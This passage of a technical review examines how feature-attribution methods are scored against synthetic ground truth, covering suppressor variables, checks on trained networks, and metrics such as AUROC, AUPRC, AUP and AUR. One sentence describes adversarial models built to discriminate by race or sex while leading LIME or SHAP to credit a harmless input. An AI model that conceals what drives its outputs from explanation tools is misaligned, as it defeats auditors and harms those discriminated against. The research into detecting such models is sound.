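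In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested whether the problem appears in practice. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, with the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a strong noise pattern in the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier could therefore use the upper right to remove noise from the upper left. They trained linear classifiers and measured how well each attribution method separated pixels related to the label from the others. Their main metric was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen relevant pixel ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, which is 0.5 for a random map.

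When the signal was strongest, the classifiers were almost perfect, yet LIME and permutation importance still scored only about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM scored close to 1. Permutation importance assigned much less importance to the lower left corner, which held only signal, than to the upper right, which held only noise. PatternNet, a version of Pattern for neural networks, also scored well on single images, but its map for one image looked like its average map and barely resembled the image. PatternNet may have scored well because its maps reflected the training data more than the prediction.

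These classifiers were all linear. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear tasks, using datasets of 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels. The networks had to tell T-shaped blocks from L-shaped ones on noisy backgrounds. In the hardest task, the shapes varied in position and rotation, and each covered 64 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, before blurring. The researchers required a test accuracy of at least 80%, and the networks they used averaged between 85.8% and 100%.

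Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods on backgrounds of independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, which turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors. In most cases the attribution maps were worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignored the network beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks. PatternNet and related methods lost much of their advantage once the shapes moved.

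Suppressors may not explain the whole drop. The researchers tuned the signal's strength to reach the accuracy threshold, and for moving shapes the signal's weight in the image was 0.575 in independent noise but 0.375 in smoothed noise. A smooth background also contains few edges, which helps an edge detector.

The suppressors that autocorrelated noise creates in time series matter most when the signal is short. A short calculation for the rare-time version of the opening case, with Ismail and colleagues' autoregressive background, shows that the best linear classifier gives each relevant cell a weight of 0.91 and each cell just before or after the window a weight of −0.90. A correct gradient map therefore highlights 200 cells almost equally, although half of them carry no signal. In the rare-feature version, the same noise creates no suppressors, but the first and last steps get ten times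 the weight of the others.

### Is credit for a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues propose that, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind, a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically related to the label, which they call the statistical association property. If a method lacks this property, a doctor may reject a good model because the attribution map highlights something unrelated to the disease, or a scientist looking for new risk factors may follow a false lead. They also question whether the model "uses" a suppressor at all, because when the noise d changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and f stays the same.

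On the other view, an attribution map should describe what the model does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between ground truth about how the data were generated and ground truth about what influences the model's prediction. They adopt the second, even for models that rely on spurious correlations. By this standard, the score for x₂ in the example above is correct, because the output would change from 1 to −1 if the sensor that records x₂ failed and returned 0.

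No method can satisfy both the statistical association property and one of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, which requires credit for an input whenever the example and the reference differ only in that input and the outputs differ. Suppose x₁ is −1 in both the example and the reference, while x₂ is −2 in the example and 0 in the reference. The axiom then requires credit for x₂, which the statistical association property forbids.

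The property also handles interactions poorly. Neither XOR feature is informative on its own, so the property, taken literally, would forbid crediting either, although every classifier needs both. Clark and colleagues include an XOR task and count its shapes as relevant, because their definition also covers inputs that the designer linked to the label by construction. That seems right, but it means statistical association alone can't define the relevant set.

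Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that developers need to know these features to remove unused inputs. So in a test of attribution methods, if the model depends on a suppressor and the map shows it, a low score reflects a flaw in the mask. Their warning still applies to anyone who reads the map as a list of causes or risk factors. Test designers can avoid the problem by generating independent noise, but if the noise has to be correlated, they should mark suppressors separately from decoys.

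### Planted cells that point the wrong way

Even without suppressors or redundancy, a correct attribution map of one series may not match the mask. In the opening case, the noise reverses the sign of a planted cell with probability Φ(−1), or about 16%, so about 16 of the 100 planted cells in a typical positive series are negative and look more like the other class. This figure is calculated from the normal distribution, not taken from a published experiment.

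The best classifier weights all 100 relevant cells equally. With zeros as the reference, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley values then give negative scores to the 16 cells that counted against the prediction. These scores are correct, but an evaluator who ranks cells from the highest score to the lowest will place those 16 below every decoy, because the decoys score zero. The map will then appear to have missed 16% of the relevant cells.

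Wilming and colleagues take the absolute value of every score in their image experiment. This moves cells with negative scores back above the decoys, but it no longer distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. Averaging the maps of many series would also help when the signal has a fixed position, but it would not test the map of a single prediction.

The signal is weak so that the network has to use more of the planted cells, but weakening it also increases the share of reversed cells, which is 38% at μ = 0.3.

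### Testing a trained network

The designer controls the generator, so besides measuring accuracy, she can redraw the decoys while keeping the planted cells and see whether the output changes. She can also redraw planted cells from the background noise, which removes their signal, and see whether accuracy falls.

The table shows the results these checks would give for three simple networks on the dataset specified earlier, with two planted features, 50 steps and μ = 0.3. The results are calculated, not measured. Each network computes a fixed weighted sum of the cells. The first weights all 100 planted cells equally. The second uses only one of the two features. The third is like the first, but also gives each of the 2,400 decoys a tenth of the weight of a planted cell.

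| Check | Both features | First feature only | Both features and some weight on decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new series | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Typical change in the score after redrawing decoys, relative to its average size | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Accuracy after redrawing both planted features as noise | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after redrawing the first feature | 93.3% | 50% | 91.1% |
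| Accuracy after redrawing the second feature | 93.3% | 98.3% | 91.1% |

Accuracy is the usual check. Baer describes the reasoning: if the planted feature is the only difference between the classes and the model is accurate, the model probably relies on that feature. Domeniconi and colleagues make a similar assumption about their shapes. High accuracy rules out networks that never learned the task, but it is a poor measure of how many planted cells a network uses. With independent noise, a network can pass Ismail and colleagues' 95% threshold using only three planted cells when μ = 1, but it needs at least 31 when μ = 0.3.

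Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on decoys. The third network is nearly as accurate as the first, but decoys account for about 70% of its absolute gradient-times-input scores, summed across all cells, because there are 24 times as many of them. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would blame the attribution method for highlighting decoys, even though the map correctly shows what the network uses.

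Redrawing the decoys identifies the third network. The evaluator should watch the score as well as the predicted class, because the class rarely changes when the signal is strong. If the noise is autocorrelated, redrawing the decoys independently also breaks their relation to the planted cells and creates series that never occur in the data. The test then detects reliance on suppressors as well as on useless inputs. To test only for reliance on useless inputs, the designer can redraw the decoys conditional on the noise in the planted cells, which she knows because she generated it.

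Redrawing all the planted cells tests for shortcuts. If accuracy falls to 50%, the data contain no other trace of the label that the network can use. If it stays above 50%, the generator is leaking the label elsewhere, as can happen when each series is rescaled. To find out which planted cells the network uses, the designer must redraw them in groups, as in the last two rows of the table. With μ = 1, the first network would still be almost always right after losing one feature, so the designer should watch the score in that case too.

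Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this kind of check to define the ground truth. They build on an earlier test with artificial pictures of birds, in which a program can remove a beak or a wing without leaving a hole in the image. A part's importance is the drop in the model's output when the program removes that part.

This check bases the answer on the model being evaluated, which a mask drawn in advance cannot do. But feature ablation computes the same quantity, so a benchmark built on this check favours ablation over methods that divide credit differently. In the model that takes the maximum of ten copies, all ten would be scored as unimportant. The check works best when the inputs don't duplicate one another.

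A white-box function makes these checks unnecessary, but it needs usable gradients. A rule such as "positive if x₁ is above 0" has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods fail on it regardless of which inputs are relevant. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore consider rule-based classifiers suitable only for methods that use just inputs and outputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar's sum of squares avoids this problem because its slope is nonzero for every relevant input that is not itself zero.

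### Checking a learned rule case by case

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) check trained networks more thoroughly than most studies do. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64-by-64-pixel images with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a 10-by-10-pixel box and a 4-by-4-pixel box. The small box covers 0.4% of the image. A rule such as "positive if both boxes are present" assigns a label to each of the 12 possible combinations of objects, including those with some objects missing.

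Kim and colleagues train a network on all the combinations that the rule covers and test it on new images of each combination. Many pairs of combinations differ in a single object. If the network is almost always right on both, the researchers can tell whether adding that object changes its answer. They do this for seven rules. Two of the rules depend on one object and five depend on several. One of the five is "if the small box is present, go by the large box, and otherwise go by the letter".

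A map counts as successful if more than half of its total attribution falls on the relevant objects. For the two simple rules, most methods passed on average, though the gradient and SmoothGrad did not. All methods did worse when irrelevant objects were visible, even though the rule was the same. For the five complex rules, average scores were mostly below one half, and the best methods only just reached it. Only one method succeeded on every combination that mixed relevant and irrelevant objects, and it did so only for the rule about both boxes. This was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out which rule the network followed. Scores fell further when the backgrounds were photographs of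 baseball stadiums.

This is strong evidence against the methods, because the researchers confirmed that the networks had learned the rules. However, they checked only the networks' labels, while attribution methods explain scores. For example, a model could compute 10 · (box present) + 3 · (letter present) − 5 and answer "positive" when the result is above zero. It would give the right label for "positive if the box is present" in all four combinations, but the letter would still change its score by 3. A map that gave the letter some credit would therefore be correct, yet SMERF would count that credit as misplaced. Comparing the networks' scores between paired combinations, as well as their labels, would show how much of the misplaced credit has this cause.

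In the conditional rules, as in the positional layouts, what is missing from an image is also evidence. When an image contains only a letter, the network must also check the empty parts of the image for the small box, but the answer key marks only the letter.

### An objection to planted answers

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to fixed answer keys in general. Some benchmarks give each example its own key and use it whichever model the evaluator wants to explain. Two models that rely on different inputs then have the same "correct" map, which can't be right for both. Other benchmarks use a linear model's coefficients as the key for every example, so the key can't vary between examples.

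Part of their argument concerns the metric more than the key. They show that, for linear models with two inputs, common metrics give a map the same score whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01, because those metrics compare only ranks and signs. A metric that compared the sizes of the attributions would distinguish the two models.

The complaint about masks is harder to dismiss because, in the example of the ten copies, three models with identical accuracy need three different maps. Baer cites the critique and answers with the argument from accuracy, adding that shortcuts can defeat it. That argument supports the claim that a model uses some of the planted inputs, but not that it uses all of them. Wilming and colleagues accept this. They treat the mask as the largest set of inputs that a method may reasonably highlight, and prefer to penalise credit outside it more than omissions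 within it. Redrawing planted cells in groups is a better reply because it tests the particular model to be explained.

Rawal and colleagues propose a method, AXE, that scores maps without an answer key. For each example, AXE takes the n inputs that the map ranks highest and finds the other examples in the data that are most similar in those inputs. It then predicts the model's output on the original example from the model's outputs on these neighbours. A map scores well if the predictions are accurate. If a model uses only the first of two inputs, a map that ranks this input first scores about 1, and a map that ranks the other first scores about 0.5.

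Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on adversarial models built to discriminate by race or sex while making LIME or SHAP attribute their outputs to a harmless input. AXE scored the accurate maps higher in all ten cases, while two metrics that alter inputs and measure the change in output failed in three and seven cases. The result is impressive, but it depends on knowing which input the models used, so the test of their alternative to planted answers itself required a planted answer. Their critique applies to masks defined without reference to the model, and largely doesn't apply to tests in which the evaluator knows what the model uses.

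AXE measures whether an input is statistically related to the model's output, not whether the output depends on it. If a model uses only the first of ten identical inputs, a map that names the second has exactly the same neighbours and gets a perfect score. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses AXE to study Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform about equally well but may work differently. Models that use different copies of the same input are an extreme case, and AXE cannot tell them apart because it never runs them on altered inputs.

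## Scoring a map when relevant inputs are rare

Once an evaluator has confirmed that a network uses the planted cells, she can fairly score attribution maps against the ground-truth mask. The score still depends heavily on the metric. When only 5% of cells are relevant, two reasonable metrics can give the same map scores of 0.49 and 0.98. Two other metrics, AUP and AUR, are defined differently in different papers.

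Crabbé and van der Schaar report white-box tests on a grid of 2,500 cells, of which 125 are relevant. If a map highlights 90% of the relevant cells and 5% of the irrelevant ones at some cut-off, it highlights about 113 relevant cells and 119 irrelevant ones. Its precision is then 0.49, so slightly more than half of the highlighted cells are irrelevant.

### Ranking metrics and the base rate

AUROC is the chance that a random relevant cell outranks a random decoy. It is also the area under the curve that plots the share of relevant cells accepted against the share of decoys accepted as the cut-off moves down the ranking. One cut-off isn't enough to calculate this area, but we can estimate it by assuming that both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance. The means are then 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2.93/√2), or about 0.98.

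AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.84 for the same map. The table shows the effect of changing the base rate while keeping the two score distributions fixed. The top-p hit rate is the share of the highest-scoring cells that are relevant, when the number of cells selected equals the number of relevant cells. The top-2p hit rate is the share of all relevant cells found when twice as many cells are selected. All the values are calculated from the normal distributions, not measured.

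| Metric | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUPRC | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Top-p hit rate | 1 in 14 wrong (0.93) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Top-2p hit rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

AUROC does not depend on the ratio of relevant cells to decoys, because it calculates the true positive rate only over relevant cells and the false positive rate only over decoys. It is therefore suitable for comparing how well a method separates the two groups in sparse and dense datasets, but it is a poor guide to what share of the highlighted cells are relevant.

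AUROC also treats all misranked pairs alike, wherever they occur in the ranking. Suppose one map places 57 decoys above all 125 relevant cells and ranks everything else correctly. A second map places 122 relevant cells at the very top and the other three at the very bottom. Both have an AUROC of 0.976, but the top 50 cells are all irrelevant in the first map and all relevant in the second. AUPRC is 0.47 for the first map and 0.98 for the second.

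A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, so 0.30 is a poor score at a base rate of 30% and a respectable one at 0.5%. xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, the guide to the metrics in Baer's package, therefore offers a corrected version:

(AUPRC − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

The correction sets a random ranking to 0 and a perfect one to 1, but the score still depends on prevalence. In the table's example, the same separation earns corrected values of 0.96, 0.83 and 0.56 as relevant cells become rarer. Baer's description of the correction as removing the effect of prevalence is therefore too strong.

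### Hit rates and shares of attribution

The top-p hit rate is easy to explain to a non-specialist because it is the share of the 125 top-ranked cells that are truly relevant. Precision and recall are equal at that cut-off. xaitimesynth lists the same quantity as relevance rank accuracy, so reporting both is redundant.

The top-2p hit rate shows whether the missed cells lie just below the cut-off or far down the ranking. In the example, the hit rate rises from 0.76 for the top p cells to 0.91 for the top 2p, so most of the missed cells lie just below the cut-off. However, at least half of the 250 accepted cells must be decoys, even when the top-2p hit rate is perfect.

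These metrics use only the order of the scores. Relevance mass accuracy uses their size:

sum of the scores inside the mask / sum of all scores

Suppose a map gives each relevant cell a score of 1 and each decoy 0.1. The ranking is perfect, so AUROC, AUPRC and both hit rates are 1. But there are so many decoys that they receive 237.5 of the 362.5 units of attribution, which leaves mass accuracy at only 0.34. Conversely, a map that puts all its attribution on a single relevant cell has a mass accuracy of 1, even though it misses the other 124.

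The formula for mass accuracy requires nonnegative scores. In a signed map, positive and negative scores can cancel in the denominator, so the ratio can exceed 1 or be meaningless. An evaluator should take absolute values or keep only positive scores, and state which method they used.

Some other metrics in common packages give odd results on sparse data. One is mean absolute error, which compares a map with the mask cell by cell. It is included in xaitimesynth and in tint, a software library for explaining time series models, whose documentation covers it in *White Box Metrics*. A blank map has an error of only 0.05, because it is wrong about 5% of the cells. The perfectly ranked map with 0.1 on every decoy has an error of 0.095, so the blank map scores better. Squared error ranks them correctly, with 0.05 for the blank map and 0.0095 for the perfectly ranked one.

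Normalised attribution correspondence is the mean score of the relevant cells, in standard deviations above the map's overall mean. Its maximum depends on the base rate, so a perfect binary map scores 4.4 when 5% of cells are relevant but only 1.5 when 30% are. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring cell is relevant, so it doesn't measure how well the map scores the other 124.

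How a package averages its scores can matter as much as the choice of metric. By default, xaitimesynth scores each channel of each series separately and takes the mean. This never compares one channel with another, so it can't detect when a map highlights the wrong feature, which is the mistake that rare-feature data should expose. Rare-feature tests should instead rank all 2,500 cells together.

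### Two definitions of AUP and AUR

AUP is the area under a curve of precision, and AUR is the area under a curve of recall. Papers differ in what they plot on the horizontal axis.

Ismail and colleagues choose cut-offs by shares of attribution. They accept the highest-scoring cells until those cells hold a share d of the map's total, for d = 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Their supplementary material confirms that they also weight precision and recall by the scores:

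weighted precision = scores of accepted relevant cells / scores of all accepted cells

weighted recall = scores of accepted relevant cells / scores of all relevant cells

They do this because scores drop steeply with rank, so adjacent ranks can have very different scores. They calculate the curves at "different levels of degradation", which appears to mean the shares d.

If so, it follows from the formulas that their AUR can be higher for a map that wastes attribution on decoys than for a perfect map. In a perfect map, all the attribution lies on relevant cells, so the cells that hold 30% of the total also hold 30% of the relevant attribution. Weighted recall therefore equals d at every cut-off, and AUR is 0.5. A randomly shuffled map also gets 0.5 on average, because its weighted recall equals d on average. The map with 1 on each relevant cell and 0.1 on each decoy gets 0.83, because all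 its relevant cells are included by the time d reaches 34%.

Their AUP doesn't have this problem. It is 1 for the perfect map, 0.71 for the map with some attribution on the decoys, and about 0.05 for the shuffled one. The area under the curve of weighted precision against weighted recall also separates a perfect map from a random one. AUR by itself therefore deserves little weight on this benchmark.

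Crabbé and van der Schaar apply a threshold to the scores after rescaling each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, they accept every cell with a rescaled score of at least τ and count each cell equally, then integrate over τ. Their appendix gives the definition. The tint code follows the same approach. It normalises the scores by default and measures the area under the curve of recall against score threshold.

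With this definition, AUR reduces to something very simple. Let A be the relevant set and |A| its size. A relevant cell with a rescaled score of 0.3 counts as found for every threshold up to 0.3 and as missed for every threshold above it. It therefore contributes 0.3 to the integral:

AUR = ∫₀¹ (share of A with m ≥ τ) dτ = (1/|A|) · Σ m, summed over A

So AUR is the mean rescaled score of the relevant cells. The decoys' scores affect it only if they set the map's minimum or maximum.

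Under this definition, AUP depends mostly on the few highest-scoring cells. Suppose one relevant cell has a rescaled score of 1 and every other cell scores below 0.01. At 99% of the thresholds, only that cell is selected, so AUP is at least 0.99 even if the rest of the ranking is random. If the top-scoring cell is instead irrelevant and the rest of the ranking is perfect, AUP is at most 0.01, while AUPRC is still 0.96.

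Negative scores distort both areas. If a map's raw scores run from −1 to 3 and the decoys score zero, rescaling raises every decoy's score to 0.25. All the decoys then pass a quarter of the thresholds, so AUP can't exceed 0.76 even when every positive score falls on a relevant cell.

The tint documentation describes AUP and AUR as the "standard" areas under the precision and recall curves. A perfect map has an AUR of 0.5 under one definition but can reach 1 under the other, so readers should check which one the researchers used before comparing values across papers.

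### What the rare-feature and rare-time tables show

Crabbé and van der Schaar apply these metrics to their white-box sum of squares. They compare four standard methods with Dynamask, their own mask-based explainer. The values are means over ten repetitions.

| Method | Rare feature: AUP | AUR | Information | Entropy | Rare time: AUP | AUR | Information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
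| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 | 252 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1,290 | 7.1 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 9 | 11.0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 49 | 48.3 |
| Permutation | 1.00 | 0.16 | 13 | 12.6 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 53 | 54.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 8 | 11.1 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 38 | 48.7 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.00 | 0.14 | 9 | 11.0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 49 | 48.3 |

AUR is a mean score and doesn't measure how many relevant cells a method finds. The AUR column therefore doesn't support Crabbé and van der Schaar's conclusion that Dynamask identifies a significantly higher portion of the truly salient features.

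For a sum of squares with zeros as the reference, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all correctly assign x² to each relevant cell, which is its actual contribution to the output, and 0 to each decoy. This map ranks every relevant cell above every decoy, unless the relevant cell's value is exactly zero. Its AUR is the average of x² over the relevant set divided by the largest x². For standard normal values, the average is 1 and the largest of 125 squares is typically about 7.7. Allowing for variation in the maximum, the expected AUR is about 0.13.

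This calculation does not come from the paper, and it assumes independent inputs, although the experiment's inputs were mildly autocorrelated. It uses the reported set size of 125, but counting both endpoints of the ranges would make almost no difference. The published value is 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.03 or 0.04. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reran both tests in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* and got 0.13 for all three methods. So a perfect map of this function should get an AUR of 0.14.

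The same problem appears when the scores change but their order doesn't. Taking the square root of every score in the flawless map raises its AUR from 0.13 to about 0.29. Taking the tenth root raises it to about 0.73, which is higher than Dynamask's score in either table.

Dynamask's scores, by contrast, are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so an AUR of 0.58 means that it marks roughly 58% of the relevant cells. Leaving out the rest may be sensible if they are the cells with the smallest values, which together contribute only about 4% of the function's output. But this AUR is not evidence that Dynamask finds more relevant cells than occlusion, which gives every relevant cell a positive score.

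The two tables show that Dynamask's maps have much higher contrast and include few decoys. They also show that all five methods put relevant cells at the top when a simple function is known exactly, so sparsity alone didn't make any of them fail. The tables cannot show which method ranks the cells best, because they don't report AUPRC or the top-p hit rate, either of which would measure this. Liu and colleagues also observe that AUP doesn't distinguish between methods in sparse cases.

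Crabbé and van der Schaar report AUPRC for their state task, which uses a trained network. Dynamask scores far higher than Integrated Gradients on AUP (0.88 to 0.56), but the gap is much smaller on the two ranking metrics, AUPRC (0.85 to 0.79) and AUROC (0.93 to 0.91). Dynamask still ranks inputs better, but most of the gap in AUP comes from how the methods spread their scores between 0 and 1.

### Mask information and mask entropy

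The other two columns measure how decisive a map is. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat each rescaled score m as if it were the probability that the cell matters. Over the relevant set A, they define:

mask information = −Σ ln(1 − m)

mask entropy = −Σ [m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

A good map has high information and low entropy. Crabbé and van der Schaar give an example with ten cells. One map scores three cells at 0.9 and seven at 0, and another scores all ten at 0.5. Both have information of about 6.9, but the first has an entropy of 0.98 and the second has an entropy of 6.93. This matches the intuition that a reader learns very little from the second map.

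Neither metric makes sense alone. A blank map has zero entropy, the best possible value, because none of its scores are ambiguous, even though it misses every relevant cell. A map that scores nearly every cell in the grid at 1 has perfect entropy and very high information, because both sums include only the relevant cells. Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a version of information that divides by the total over the whole grid. This version would give the second map a score of only about 0.05, but their tables use the undivided sums.

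Information also depends on a constant in the code. A relevant cell with a score of exactly 1 would make Information infinite, so tint's code adds 0.00001 inside the logarithm, which caps each cell's contribution at 16.6. A smaller constant would give the same map a higher Information value. Rescaling always sets the highest score in a map to 1, so the top-ranked cell contributes 16.6 whenever it is relevant.

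The two published tables also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Occlusion has the same AUR in both, and the relevant set is the same size, but occlusion's entropy is 11.0 in the rare-feature test and 48.3 in the rare-time test. For 125 squared normal values, the expected entropy is roughly 33 with the natural logarithm, as in the paper's formula, and roughly 48 with base 2, as in tint's code. The rare-time figure therefore fits a base 2 logarithm and 125 cells.

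The rare-feature figure fits neither version, but it would fit a sum over about 25 cells, the number of relevant steps for one feature rather than all five. Dynamask's information of 252 also fits that sum, since 58% of 25 cells at 16.6 each comes to 241. This is an inference from the numbers, and the original code may contain another explanation. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the tests, occlusion had almost the same entropy in both layouts. Readers can safely compare methods within each of the original tables, but not conclude that maps are sharper when features are rare than when time steps are.

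### Where a reader should cut

AUR and entropy are useful even though they depend on scaling, because scaling matters to the person who reads the map. In a test, the evaluator knows that 125 cells are relevant and can cut the ranking there, but a doctor with a real patient's record doesn't know how many cells are relevant. If she accepts every cell with at least half the maximum score, she gets only about six of the 125 relevant cells from the flawless map of squares. If she lowers the threshold to a tenth of the maximum, she gets about 48.

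For the white-box function, the reader can simply accept every cell with a score above zero. In a trained network, the decoys rarely score exactly zero, so there may be no visible gap between them and the weaker relevant cells. With a near-binary map, the reader doesn't have to decide where to put the cutoff. AUPRC doesn't measure this practical benefit because it depends only on the order of the scores. Judged by AUR, the best maps in Liu and colleagues' rerun come close to reproducing the mask. Their own method had an AUR of 0.97 and an AUP of 1.00 in the rare-time test.

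A near-binary map can misjudge which inputs are relevant, and it hides the information a reader would need to notice the mistake. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that Integrated Gradients scored 87% of the inputs in the state task above 0.5, compared with 32% for Dynamask, when only a third were relevant. Dynamask therefore works better there with a cut-off of 0.5, but that value has no special meaning for Integrated Gradients, whose AUPRC shows that a better cut-off was available.

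A near-binary map also discards real differences. In the sum of squares, a cell with the value 3 contributes 900 times as much as a cell with the value 0.1. Scoring both cells 1 is correct if the map is meant to show which cells the function reads, but misleading if it is meant to show how much each cell added to this output, which requires a graded map.

The fairest comparison evaluates rankings and cut-offs separately. The evaluator first compares the rankings, then applies a cut-off rule that doesn't use the mask, such as a threshold chosen on separate data, and reports the number of accepted cells with their precision and recall. She should give graded methods the same cut-off tuning as mask-based ones, since tuning only the mask-based methods would give them an advantage unrelated to attribution.

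### Which metrics to report together

For sparse data, papers should report AUPRC and the top-p hit rate first, always with the base rate. Adding AUROC helps when comparing datasets with different base rates. Relevance mass accuracy shows how much attribution falls on decoys, which the ranking metrics miss. If a paper claims that its maps are easier to read, it should also report precision and recall at the chosen cut-off, with entropy as a supplement. AUR over score thresholds is the mean rescaled score of the relevant cells and is best labelled that way.

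Two controls help interpret all of these. One is a shuffled map, which Ismail and colleagues make by picking an attribution method at random and permuting its scores across the cells. This keeps the distribution of scores but removes any connection with position. The other is the ground-truth mask, scored as if a method had produced it. The table gives the expected results at a base rate of 5%.

| Metric | Shuffled map | The mask itself |
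|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.05 | 1 |
| Top-p hit rate | 0.05 | 1 |
| Top-2p hit rate | 0.10 | 1 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.05 | 1 |
| AUP over shares of attribution | 0.05 | 1 |
| AUR over shares of attribution | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUP over score thresholds | 0.05 | 1 |
| AUR over score thresholds | the map's mean rescaled score | 1 |

Scoring the mask can also reveal problems in software. The tint code calculates AUP by drawing straight lines between the precision values at the thresholds that occur in the map. An exactly binary mask has only two thresholds, 0 and 1. At 0 every cell passes and precision is 0.05, while at 1 precision is 1. With a current version of the underlying curve function, the area for a perfect answer should therefore be 0.53. This has little effect on maps with many intermediate scores, but a method that produces only zeros and ones would look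 mediocre.

The shuffle needs repeating because a single random map is a noisy control. With 125 relevant cells, a shuffled map's top-p hit rate has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. With only five relevant cells, the hit rate for a single series changes in steps of 0.2, so the evaluator has to average over many series to compare methods reliably.

An evaluator can compare a sparse layout with a dense one by equalising their base rates. Suppose a method has a lower AUPRC on rare-feature data than on a normal box that covers 35% of the grid. The evaluator can rescore the rare-feature maps using all 125 relevant cells and a random 232 of the 2,375 irrelevant ones, which raises the base rate to 35%, and average the scores over many such draws. If the gap disappears, the base rate explains it, but if some of it remains, the method or the network is handling the sparse case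 worse.

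## Irrelevant inputs that receive importance

Even when the base rates match, a method can score worse on sparse data because its maps give importance to decoys. Each decoy may get very little, but sparse datasets have many of them. The largest XOR dataset has two relevant features and 2,046 decoys. If a map gives each relevant feature a score of 1 and the decoys an average of 0.01, the relevant features get 2 units of attribution in total and the decoys get 20.46, so 91% of the attribution goes to decoys.

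That map could still rank the two features first if both outscore every decoy, but the largest decoy score grows with the number of decoys. Suppose the decoys' scores are normal noise around zero and the evaluator ranks features by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. The largest of 6 decoy scores is typically about 1.6 standard deviations, and the largest of 2,046 is about 3.6. A relevant feature with a score of 2.5 standard deviations would outrank all 6 decoys 93% of the time, but about 25 of the 2,046 decoys would outrank it. These figures are calculated from the assumed normal distribution, not measured in an experiment.

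Averaging attribution maps over many examples doesn't remove noise that comes from the network's weights. An irrelevant input with too much weight has that same weight in every example, so its average absolute score stays above zero.

### How training puts weight on decoys

Decoys get some weight because a model can learn chance differences between the classes in its training sample. This weight is easy to calculate for the dataset specified earlier and the simple classifier that weights each cell by half the difference between the cell's averages in the two classes. With μ = 0.3, a planted cell gets a weight near 0.3, while a decoy's weight is pure sampling error, with a standard deviation of 1/√n for n training series. The table shows the calculated consequences.

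| Training series | Typical weight error | Accuracy on new series | Share of the absolute gradient on decoys | Top-100 hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 39% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.6% | 67% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 94% | 86% | 69% |

With 1,000 series, the classifier resembles the third network in the earlier table of checks, though its gradient still ranks every planted cell above every decoy. With 100 series, the ranking gets worse too. The map is correct in all three rows because the classifier actually has these weights.

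This is an easy case because each planted cell is informative on its own. Attribution gets much harder when the relevant features act jointly and the decoys outnumber the training samples.

### Twenty methods and up to 2,046 decoys

Passemiers and colleagues tested this on the five datasets described earlier: RING, XOR, their two combinations and DAG. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 16 units. They rescaled the inputs to between −1 and 1 and added a little noise during training. They also penalised the sum of squared weights (an L2 penalty) and stopped training when the error on a held-out fifth of the training data had not fallen for five epochs. In each of six rounds, they trained on five-sixths of the samples and computed attribution maps for the rest, using zeros as the reference for methods that needed one. They then averaged the absolute scores to produce a single ranking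 of the features.

Ten of the twenty methods are attribution methods applied to this network. They include all seven from the opening section, plus DeepLift, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which change the rules for passing a score backwards through the layers. Six are neural networks that select features while they train, among them LassoNet and two versions of CancelOut. The remaining four don't use neural networks:

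- A random forest combines 500 decision trees and scores a feature by how well the splits on it separate the classes.
- TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for the same forest.
- mRMR picks features that are informative individually and don't repeat each other.
- Relief compares each sample with its nearest neighbours in both classes.

The table gives top-p hit rates in percent, averaged over all dataset sizes. The last row gives the calculated hit rate for a random ranking.

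| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG (7 causes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attribution methods | 23.5–26.5 | 52.3–54.5 | 32.9–36.2 | 55.3–56.4 | 14.3–19.0 |
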